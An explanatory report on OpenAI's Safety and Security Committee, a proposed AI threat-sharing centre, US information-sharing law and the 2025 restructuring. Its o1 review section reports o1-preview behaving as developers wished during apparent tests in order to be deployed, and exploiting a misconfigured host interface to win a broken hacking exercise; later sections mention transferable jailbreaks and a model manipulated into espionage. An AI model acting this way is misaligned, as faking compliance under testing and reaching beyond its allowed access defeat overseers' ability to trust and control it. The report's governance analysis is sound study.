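OpenAI also planned a single safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. Approving the framework was the only decision in the announcement reserved for the committee alone. It could matter a lot, because once specific criteria exist, an executive who wants to release a model that fails them has to ask for an exception. Without criteria, the directors have to object on their own judgement, usually with a launch date approaching.

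The committee, "along with the full board", would oversee model launches and have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

### What the wording leaves open

The phrase "along with the full board" could plausibly mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release, or that they can do so only together. If they must act together, the committee gained no power of its own, because the board could already delay any product. The board had nine directors that September, so the four committee members would have needed at least one more vote for a majority.

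Journalists reported the sentence differently. Morris wrote that the committee would have the authority to delay launches and left out the full board, while The Decoder kept the qualification. OpenAI's later descriptions also differ. In February 2025, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) stated that the SSC "has the authority to delay a release" and did not mention the full board. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published two months later, sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. Under this framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes all final decisions on whether to deploy a model. The SSC can review those decisions and require reports from management, but it is the board that "may reverse a decision".

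The 2025 framework deserves more weight than the February document because it is a formal policy with a section on who decides what, while the February document is a progress report written for a summit. The framework suggests that the committee could raise safety concerns but needed the board to act on them. An unpublished charter may give the committee more power. Even without a veto, the committee would be awkward to overrule. If its four members formally objected to a launch and the other directors went ahead, the minutes would show that the board had disregarded a safety warning, and a state attorney general could use that record against the directors.

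The committee's power to delay also applied only to a "release". OpenAI's rules at the time barred further development of any model that scored above "high" for risk after safeguards, so the company accepted that a model could be dangerous before anyone outside used it. For instance, thieves could steal it, or employees could give it access to internal systems. The committee oversaw development processes, but the announcement gave it no power to halt a training run or restrict a model's use inside the company.

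OpenAI did not say who would appoint the committee's members, how long they would serve or who could remove them. A full board normally does all of this for its committees, and Altman sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI also did not say who would decide that a safety concern had been "addressed" and that a delayed release could go ahead. If management made that decision, a delay could be very short.

### The five recommendations

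The committee made recommendations in five areas, the first of which was independent governance. OpenAI said it was adopting all the recommendations, though it published a summary rather than the committee's report. Outsiders could check some of these promises much more easily than others.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI undertook to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent governance | Replace the first committee with four directors from outside management | The list of members, but not how they reach decisions |
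| Stronger security | Divide up internal access to information, add staff to round-the-clock security teams, keep investing in protection | Very little, since OpenAI gave no numbers or dates |
| Transparency | Look for more ways to share and explain its safety work | Whether each new model gets a system card, and whether the card describes the model on sale |
| Outside collaboration | Explore more independent testing and push for industry standards | Whether testers confirm that they had access, and what they publish |
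| A single safety framework | Set launch criteria that the committee approves | Whether OpenAI publishes the criteria and its releases meet them |

The security recommendation also included the proposal for an ISAC. Many of the undertakings had no definite end point, and promises to "look for" or "explore" something are hard to break. OpenAI set no deadline for any of the five recommendations.

OpenAI's transparency about safety testing came into question in December 2024, when it released the full version of its o1 model with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safety test results. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi objected that some results in the card seemed to come from a different version of the model. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released version and had received no substantive answer two days later. The card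 (OpenAI, 2024) lists two versions. OpenAI ran the basic safety evaluations on the one released on 5 December, but the outside testing and the evaluations for catastrophic risk used a near-final version. OpenAI considered the later changes too minor to affect those results. That may be correct, but readers had to take the company's word for it on the tests that matter most for a decision to release.

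Outside testing is easier to verify because the testers can report on it themselves. OpenAI signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, in August 2024. Both that institute and its British counterpart tested o1 before its full release, but OpenAI left their results out of the o1 system card.

The promised single framework is harder to trace. It may be the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, but that document's rules on amendment do not include the committee's right of approval. Under those rules, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends changes, and management makes the final decision through the ordinary procedure. The committee may still have approved the text privately, but readers cannot tell from the framework.

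### The review of o1

OpenAI reported one case that the committee had handled in 2024, the launch of o1. The o1 models work through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which made them much better at mathematics. OpenAI's *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems* (2024) reports that its reasoning model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. OpenAI released two o1 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September.

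A director reviewing the launch would have had many questions to ask. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a staff group that OpenAI had announced in its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, rated both models "medium" for overall risk, the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed release. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) explained that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes laboratory skills.

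Two outside groups had also tested the models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gave o1-preview a goal and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In some runs, the model behaved as the developers wished during what it took to be a test, and wrote in its reasoning that it did so in order to be deployed. Apollo concluded that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. It did not believe that this could lead to catastrophe, but said that current tests could not rule it out. The scenarios were artificial and nudged the model strongly towards its goal, so the results are better evidence of its abilities than of its behaviour in ordinary use.

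METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks without help, received o1-preview on 3 September and had to finish by 9 September. It found that the models did no better on its tasks than the best public model of the time, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, partly because small changes to the software around the models had improved the results considerably.

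OpenAI's own testers gave o1-preview a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine that hosted the exercise, and used it to start a modified copy of the target that printed the answer. The version tested lacked the full safety training. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign but wrote that it showed elements of power seeking, because the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible.

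This evidence shows that the committee had a real decision to consider, though not that OpenAI should have held the model back. METR had six days of access to o1-preview and did not establish a firm upper limit on its abilities, so the committee could reasonably have asked METR to take another two weeks.

OpenAI disclosed very little about what the committee did with the evidence. The o1 launch announcement mentioned "board-level review processes, including by our Safety & Security Committee". Four days later, OpenAI added that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the safety evaluations, and that the board had also reviewed the safety assessment. It did not say when the review took place, or whether the directors had asked for changes, disagreed with one another or spoken to Apollo or METR.

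It is also unclear which committee reviewed o1. Firstpost's *Sam Altman steps down from OpenAI board's safety and security committee* put the review after Altman's departure, but OpenAI did not say this. The launch announcement shows that some review had taken place by 12 September, and on 16 September OpenAI still wrote that the SSC "will become" independent. More likely, the first committee reviewed o1 while Altman and the heads of the safety teams were still on it. If so, the independent committee had not yet handled a case of its own when OpenAI cited o1 as an example of its work.

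### The committee against the six conditions

The September committee's membership was a great improvement. None of its members worked for OpenAI, and D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, which is better evidence of independence than most directors can offer. But members did have outside interests. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* drew attention to D'Angelo's investments in start-ups. He also ran Quora, whose Poe app sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors, so OpenAI was both a supplier and a rival to Quora. Under the stock exchange's test, his independence would depend on how much money passed between the two companies each year, a figure neither published. Kolter had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a start-up that tests the security of AI models. A stake in such a company is a reason to want good relations with AI developers, but the work also provides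 the kind of expertise the committee needed.

The committee's weakest point was how its members were appointed and removed. They had no published terms and no stated protection against removal. Altman had one of the board's nine votes and could not remove anyone by himself. But he had already prevailed over a majority of directors in 2023, when employees revolted.

The committee depended heavily on management for information. Company leadership briefed it, drawing on analysis from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints under the 2025 framework. This arrangement, though common enough at other companies, was a particular concern at OpenAI because Toner had said four months before the announcement that Altman repeatedly gave the old board inaccurate information about safety processes. A right to question staff and outside testers in private would have been an obvious remedy,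 but the announcement mentioned only "regular engagement".

The committee had a stated power to stop a release. Boeing's safety committee apparently lacked a comparable power, and Google's advisory council never came close to having one. The power's weaknesses were that the committee shared it with the board, that it did not cover training or internal use, and that OpenAI reported no use of it in 2024.

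OpenAI announced no budget, staff or lawyers for the committee. In May it had promised to retain outside experts to support the committee's work, and named two former officials, John Carlin and Rob Joyce, who was already advising OpenAI on security. An audit committee, by contrast, hires its own advisers and decides what the company must pay them. Four part-time directors without staff would have struggled to check a system card with dozens of pages of technical results, let alone the raw data behind it.

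OpenAI disclosed more about the committee than Google had about its ethics board. The public knew the members' names and roughly what they were there to do, but not the committee's formal powers, how often it met or what it had decided about any model, including o1.

### Whether directors can be independent of their own board

Much of the criticism in September concerned the word "independent". Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) put the word in quotation marks and noted that the committee consisted of existing directors. heise online made the same objection and compared the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, whose members do not sit on Meta's board of directors.

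This objection is weaker than it looks, because directors have legal authority over a company and outsiders do not. That is why the rules for audit committees require every member to sit on the board. Meta's Oversight Board does make binding decisions, but overruling Meta on a single post costs the company far less than delaying a major product would. An outside panel would also have had to negotiate for access to unreleased models and confidential test results, which directors can demand in their role. A committee meant to delay releases at short notice therefore needs directors on it.

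Sitting on the full board caused another problem, because the same four people also had to vote on the company's finances. ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024) noted that OpenAI was raising money in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $150 billion, and Time cited a Reuters report that the deal might depend on changing the company's corporate structure. A director could hardly consider delaying a flagship model that month without thinking about the investors. Firstpost mentioned concerns that the committee would be reluctant to do anything that seriously affected OpenAI's commercial ambitions. There was no known example of such reluctance, but the committee was new and its only known case was o1.

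Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats after trying to exercise this kind of authority, doubted that any board structure would be enough. They had written in The Economist that May that "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable" without external oversight, and they wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Altman had also called for regulation, but in 2024 OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have required developers to adopt safety protocols. More than 30 current and former OpenAI employees publicly supported the bill.

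## The 2024 proposal for an AI information-sharing centre, and how such centres work

OpenAI raised the idea of an ISAC for the AI industry in one sentence of the security section of its September 2024 announcement. It wrote that it was "carefully evaluating" a centre through which AI companies would share threat intelligence, or information about attackers, and gave this as an example of the opportunities for collaboration that the committee's review had identified. OpenAI named no partners, budget or date, and did not say whether the government would take part.

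The stated purpose was resilience "against cyber threats", so the centre would have dealt with people who attack AI companies, typically by trying to steal a model's weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief needs them to run a copy. The proposal did not mention models that deceive their testers, which are a different kind of problem. Criminals who use a chatbot to write malware are a less clear case. OpenAI already shared some information about them. In February 2024, it and Microsoft had exposed hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that were using OpenAI's models.

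### Where the centres come from

President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the country's power grids, telephone networks and payment systems, and the government could not help protect these systems without knowing who was attacking them. The directive encouraged industry to create a centre that would collect reports of attacks, analyse them, remove sensitive details and share the results. It suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a partial model. It also specified that the centre should have no regulatory or law-enforcement role, since companies would be unlikely to share information with a body that could punish them.

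The directive proposed a single centre, but companies built a separate one for each sector. Financial firms opened the first, now called FS-ISAC, in October 1999. They had good reason to start early, because criminals who find a way to rob one bank usually try it on others.

In May 2000 the financial centre learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies, according to CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. The centre was meant to warn its members, which did not include the government. An AI centre limited to frontier developers would have the same limitation, because hospitals, software companies and small laboratories that use the same models would not be warned unless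 someone had arranged to tell them.

### One report, from detection to defence

The following case is invented, but its steps are typical of a well-run centre. Three engineers at an AI company receive job offers by e-mail, each with an attached document. One engineer opens the document, which runs hidden code designed to copy the credentials for stored model weights. The security team notices the unusual login attempt and traces it to the document.

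The team sends the centre a report through a members' portal or in a format that other members' software can read. The report includes the address of the server that the code contacted, a digital fingerprint that identifies identical copies of the file, and the wording of the e-mail. The team can leave out what the intruder accessed and how much the clean-up cost.

The company then removes the engineers' names. If it has asked for anonymity, the centre's staff also remove anything that would identify the company. Removing these details can make the warning less useful. If the code looked for an unusual storage tool that only one developer uses, naming the tool would help defenders understand the attack but would also reveal the victim.

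Analysts at the centre then run the file on an isolated machine and compare the report with earlier ones. They may find that two other members have seen the same server, which suggests a campaign against the whole industry rather than an attack on one company. Without this analysis, the centre would do little more than forward warnings, and members would have to check each one themselves.

The report also needs a label that tells recipients how far they may pass it on. Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government agency devised in the early 2000s and which FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, now maintains:

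- **Red:** only the individual recipients may see the information.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it within their organisation and with clients who need it. A stricter version keeps it within the organisation.
- **Green:** recipients may share it with the wider security community but may not publish it.
- **Clear:** anyone may see it.

Our invented company might label its account of the break-in red and the server address green. The protocol has no penalties of its own, so a centre enforces the labels largely by threatening to exclude members who ignore them.

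Finally, the centre sends an alert. Other members block the server, search their records for the file's fingerprint and warn their engineers about the job offers. Speed matters because attackers can switch to a new server within hours. If another member finds the file, it reports back, and the analysts learn more about the campaign. But the centre cannot make members act on an alert, and it may never find out which of them ignored it.

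### Who pays for it

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) shows how much a centre can depend on who funds it. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security has run it for state and local governments for two decades, and for most of that time federal funding kept membership free. In March 2025 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cut about $10 million of that funding, and it let the rest of the agreement end on 30 September. The nonprofit began charging for membership, and the Department of Homeland Security barred states from using its cybersecurity grants to pay the fees.

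The centre had more than 18,000 members before the change. Fees are hardest on small towns and school districts, which have the fewest security staff and so most need outside warnings. When these members leave, the centre also loses their reports, so the remaining members get less for their fees.

A year later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a pilot with MS-ISAC. The pilot offers an initial group of public bodies and water systems access to OpenAI's security models, training and hands-on help. This is useful to organisations with small budgets, but a centre that comes to rely on one AI company may find it awkward to warn its members about a flaw in that company's products.

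An AI centre would have few members, and the largest could easily afford to fund it. If they did, they could also decide whom it admits and what it investigates. A sharing centre therefore needs its own resources, one of the six conditions for independence, as much as a board committee does. Several years' funding paid in advance through a trust, as Meta arranged for its Oversight Board, would protect a centre better than annual contributions, which a member could withdraw after an embarrassing alert.

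### What the law protects

CNAS explains that a company that reported a weakness used to risk exposing proprietary information to competitors, attracting an antitrust investigation or facing a shareholder lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced these risks for companies that share "cyber threat indicators", which describe attacks or weaknesses, and "defensive measures", which are ways of stopping them.

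The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes. Before sharing an indicator, companies must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. Recipients must follow any lawful restrictions the sender imposes, so a Traffic Light label may have some legal force.

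The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving this information. When a company sends information to the federal government, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security to get this protection, though exceptions include conversations with its own regulator about a threat. The protection does not cover the break-in itself. If an intruder steals customers' data, the customers can still sue the company over the poor security that let the intruder in, even if the company promptly warned the rest of the industry.

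Legal protection evidently does not guarantee that anyone will use a particular sharing system. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the automated version of this channel had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing.

The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another investigate attacks. But the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* excludes from it price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up a market, and exchanges about prices, customer lists or "future competitive planning", which probably covers release dates and training plans. Five frontier developers could therefore warn one another about a weakness, but the Act would give them little protection if they agreed to postpone their next models until someone had fixed it.

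Information shared with the government is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and companies keep their trade-secret rights and legal privilege in it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the permitted federal uses as "cybersecurity purposes", but the U.S. Code also lets agencies use the information to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Regulators may not use it to take action against a company's lawful activities, but they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules.

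The Act does not override private contracts, so a developer that has promised to keep a business customer's data confidential must still do so. Other legal duties to report incidents also remain in force. The Act does not require a company to share information, or to warn anyone or take action after receiving it.

### A law on short extensions

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, the day federal support for MS-ISAC ended. The government shut down the next day, and the bill that ended the shutdown on 12 November revived the Act until 30 January 2026. The Act then lapsed again until President Trump signed a new extension on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). That extension applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress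 Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), and lasted until 30 September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported a further extension in another temporary funding law.

Most members of Congress who work on the subject want a longer renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the Act with the federal cybersecurity agency, which shares its initials.

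At the start of December 2026, the Act was due to expire again on 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a provision in the House's annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Congress had not agreed on a new funding law either (IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). Another temporary funding measure appeared inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, though it would renew the Act only if lawmakers included that in the text. Paul should lose control of the committee in January, when Democrats take over the Senate.

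It is uncertain how much harm the lapses did. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's estimate that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90%. But after the six-week lapse in 2025, Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* described the effect on sharing as limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing organisation for security companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. Daniel co-wrote the CNAS commentary and wants the law renewed, so he had reason to report a collapse if he had seen one. Existing members may have kept sharing information under their contracts with one another.

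Sharing with the government seems easier to disrupt. The Department of Homeland Security closed a protected forum for talks with industry in March 2025. Oil and gas companies then refused to give the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group, according to *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that supports renewal. Cybersecurity Dive warned in late 2025 that companies that had stopped sharing might not resume for an extension of only two months.

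Daniel thinks the uncertainty has mainly discouraged organisations from starting to share. For AI, this is the more serious effect, because a new centre has no established contracts or habits to sustain sharing during a lapse.

### Why companies keep quiet

In July 2024, two months before OpenAI proposed its centre, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. Executives told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual.

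Few people in the industry oppose sharing in principle, and nearly all the experts who considered the question in the 2023 survey favoured it. But the company that reports carries the burden, while its competitors get most of the benefit.

In an example with invented numbers, five firms each discover one attack a year. Reporting an attack costs a firm $4 million in staff time, legal fees and lost customers, and saves the other four firms $2 million each, or $8 million in total. If all five firms report, each spends $4 million and saves $8 million from the others' reports, for a net gain of $4 million.

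But a firm that reports nothing still receives the others' warnings. The table shows one firm's annual gain or loss in millions of dollars, first in an open centre and then in one that sends alerts only to members that report.

| How many of the other four report | It reports | It keeps quiet, open centre | It keeps quiet, alerts only for reporters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | −2 | 2 | 0 |
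| Two | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Four | 4 | 8 | 0 |

In the open centre, a firm is always $4 million better off keeping quiet than reporting, so nobody reports and all five forgo a gain of $4 million. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn made a general version of this argument in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), concluding that firms will tend to free-ride on one another without some further incentive.

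Anonymity lowers the cost of reporting. If $3 million of the $4 million cost comes from customers learning which firm was attacked, an anonymous report costs the firm only $1 million. If the centre also analyses the attack and gives the firm advice worth $2 million, reporting leaves the firm $1 million better off. But with only five firms, the others may guess which one was attacked. A 50% chance of that adds $1.5 million to the expected cost, so reporting would leave the firm $500,000 worse off on average.

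Reciprocity, shown in the last column, makes it more expensive not to report, and a firm that refuses gives up $4 million if the other four report. But reporting pays only if at least three of the others also report, so a new centre needs several companies to commit at the same time. Members may also meet the requirement with trivial reports and hide the serious ones. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires a minimum contribution from its members and scores the value of what they share, which makes it harder to get by with trivial reports but cannot reveal what a member has left out. The 2015 Act allows private centres to set such conditions, but it forbids federal agencies from withholding their own indicators from companies that do not contribute.

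A legal duty to report attacks changes a firm's incentives if the authorities can enforce it. If the fine is $20 million and the chance of detection is 25%, staying silent has an expected cost of $5 million, which makes reporting cheaper. Firms might respond by looking less carefully for attacks, since they cannot report what they have not found. Reporting to a regulator also does not help competitors unless the regulator passes the warning on.

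### Which AI events fit

An ISAC is well suited to dealing with attempts to steal model weights. The thieves use servers, stolen passwords and malicious files, as other intruders do, and other companies can search their own systems for the same traces. An alert can prevent the next theft, but it cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

Misuse campaigns are also suited to information sharing, because a user banned by one developer can open an account with another. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign, as CNAS recounts. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring. Other developers could use the attackers' account details and typical instructions to check whether the group had tried their models too. The companies would have to separate evidence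 of an attack from innocent users' private conversations.

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, are less clearly suited to information sharing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), co-written by Zico Kolter, who later became chair of OpenAI's safety committee, found that strings of text designed to defeat open models also worked on several commercial ones. They succeeded often against GPT-3.5 but rarely against Anthropic's Claude. A warning about a jailbreak may therefore be urgent for one member and almost irrelevant to another. Blocking a particular string also leaves many variations unblocked, and a detailed warning could help attackers if it leaked.

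It is also unclear whether a jailbreak legally counts as a threat indicator. The U.S. Code (2024) defines threat indicators to include methods of defeating a "security control", but it uses that term for measures that protect computer systems and the information on them. A jailbreak that extracts another customer's data would probably qualify, but one that produces instructions for a chemical weapon may not, even though it is far more dangerous, because it does not necessarily harm any computer.

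Distillation raises a similar difficulty. It involves sending a model huge numbers of questions and using the answers to train a competing model. The definition of a threat in the U.S. Code (2020) excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service, and an accused company might describe its conduct that way. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation explicitly. Even then, developers that used the warnings to agree to refuse service to a rival could come close to the boycotts that the Act does not protect.

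Misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is the type of problem least suited to an information-sharing centre. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview got around a broken hacking exercise by using a misconfigured control interface. A centre could easily warn its members to check for that mistake, but the model's readiness to exploit it is much harder to describe in an alert. Other companies cannot search for a digital fingerprint of that behaviour or remove it with a patch. They would want to know what training came before it, how often it appeared and what made it less frequent. Some of those answers are trade secrets, and the Act's protection is doubtful when a model misleads its testers without attacking any system. The company would also be reporting a fault in its own product rather than a crime against it, which gives it another reason to stay silent.

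### Aviation's reports of near misses

Aviation has a better model for such events. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

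The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

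The reporter describes in ordinary language what happened and why. NASA's analysts read the account, sometimes telephone the reporter, and then remove names and other identifying details. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped to prove when it arrived. They report urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and put many of the remaining accounts into a public database.

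Pilots also benefit from reporting, because the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In terms of the five-firm example, the system makes reporting less risky and adds a private benefit, so it does not need reciprocity.

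The greatest advantage for misaligned behaviour is that testers could report it as a narrative. A tester could describe how a model behaved, what she had expected and what she noticed too late, without having to reduce the event to a server address. Researchers could not tell from these accounts how common a problem is, because some people report much more readily than others, but a dozen similar accounts from different companies would give them a good reason to investigate.

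Copying aviation's reporting system for AI would be difficult. Pilots from different airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so they face many of the same hazards, whereas each AI developer trains its own models. The FAA could offer pilots immunity because it issues their licences. AI researchers need no licence, and they have more to fear from an employer or a confidentiality agreement, against which NASA's arrangement would not protect them. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a colleague might recognise who wrote a report from one technical detail.

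## The committee after OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

In 2024 OpenAI's only board was the nonprofit's, so every director on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had a legal duty to OpenAI's mission. Investors in the commercial company could earn only up to a fixed cap, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the committee with almost nothing to oversee. The commercial company would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and run its own business, while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a critique by the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

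Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had opened a review that October. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ran another. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the restructuring closed on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and no cap limits their profits.

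The restructuring left OpenAI with two boards, the company's and the Foundation's, and the safety committee had to belong to one of them. It would have been close to the models on the company's board, but working alongside directors who normally have to weigh shareholders' interests. The Foundation's board would give it a clearer duty but no automatic authority over the people training and selling the models.

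### What the attorneys general obtained

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Jennings secured. Most of them also appear in more detail in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

The SSC stays with the Foundation. Because the models belong to the company, the two organisations must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Without such a contract, the Foundation's main recourse in a dispute over a launch would be to replace the company's directors, which is slow and drastic.

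The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can require these measures even if the model has passed the tests in OpenAI's safety framework.

According to the memorandum, the committee already had this authority from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced that the committee would be independent. The announcement had described a power to delay releases "along with the full board", which left open whether the committee could act alone. The memorandum mentions only the committee, which is the best evidence so far that it can act alone. OpenAI has not published the resolution.

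The committee's power over training is less certain. The strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. But the committee also oversees how the company develops models, and its approval right covers those practices, so it may be able to stop a training run. This probably depends on the wording of the contract, which is also unpublished.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. Zico Kolter, chair since 2024, kept the post. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees but may not vote. He is entitled to whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. The other members may serve on both boards.

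Unusually for a PBC, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide on safety and security issues, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's certificate of incorporation, and it also covers the decisions of SSC members.

The rule is strict but leaves directors considerable discretion. Neither the memorandum nor the Delaware announcement defines a safety and security issue. A decision to release a model with known flaws is surely one, but a decision to cut the monitoring budget, or to promise investors a launch by spring, could be presented as ordinary business. The rule also does not specify how cautious directors must be, though it forbids them to release a model for the money. A director who sincerely believes that a more reckless competitor is about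 to get ahead could vote for an early release while considering only humanity's benefit.

### How long the terms last and who can enforce them

The California memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the state's Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so an employee or customer could complain to the state but would have difficulty suing under the agreement. It sets no fines, and the state would presumably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply if it found a breach.

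Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and can also take the Foundation's directors to court for neglecting their duty. Not For Private Gain argued that this would let a state intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The state would have to prove those reasons, which would be hard because directors seldom record improper motives.

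The Foundation's control is less permanent than the memorandum. It rests on a special class of shares, Class N, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can give these shares up. It must tell California at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to a material cut in the shares' rights, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan. A material change to the committee's authority requires only "advance notice", with no minimum period. The memorandum doesn't give the state a veto in either case, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court quickly.

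The memorandum requires members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff to be available every quarter. It does not require this of SSC members, who would know most about a disputed launch.

Bonta went to court in November 2026, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He accused the company of having a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore credible, but this one came after the harm, which the committee is supposed to prevent.

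### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out how a model gets from testing to release. It covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could cause at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it, and for a Critical model while still developing it.

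Suppose OpenAI trains a model that is much better than the last one at finding weaknesses in software. Its path would be roughly as follows:

1. Evaluation staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can conclude that the model has reached a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation by experts or outside testers. In this case it decides that the model is High.
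3. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which explains how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, how well the protections work and what risk remains.
4. The advisory group recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
6. The SSC oversees leadership's decision. Under the memorandum, it can demand more safeguards or halt the release, even if the advisory group and leadership have both approved it.
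7. OpenAI releases the model and reviews the safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing.

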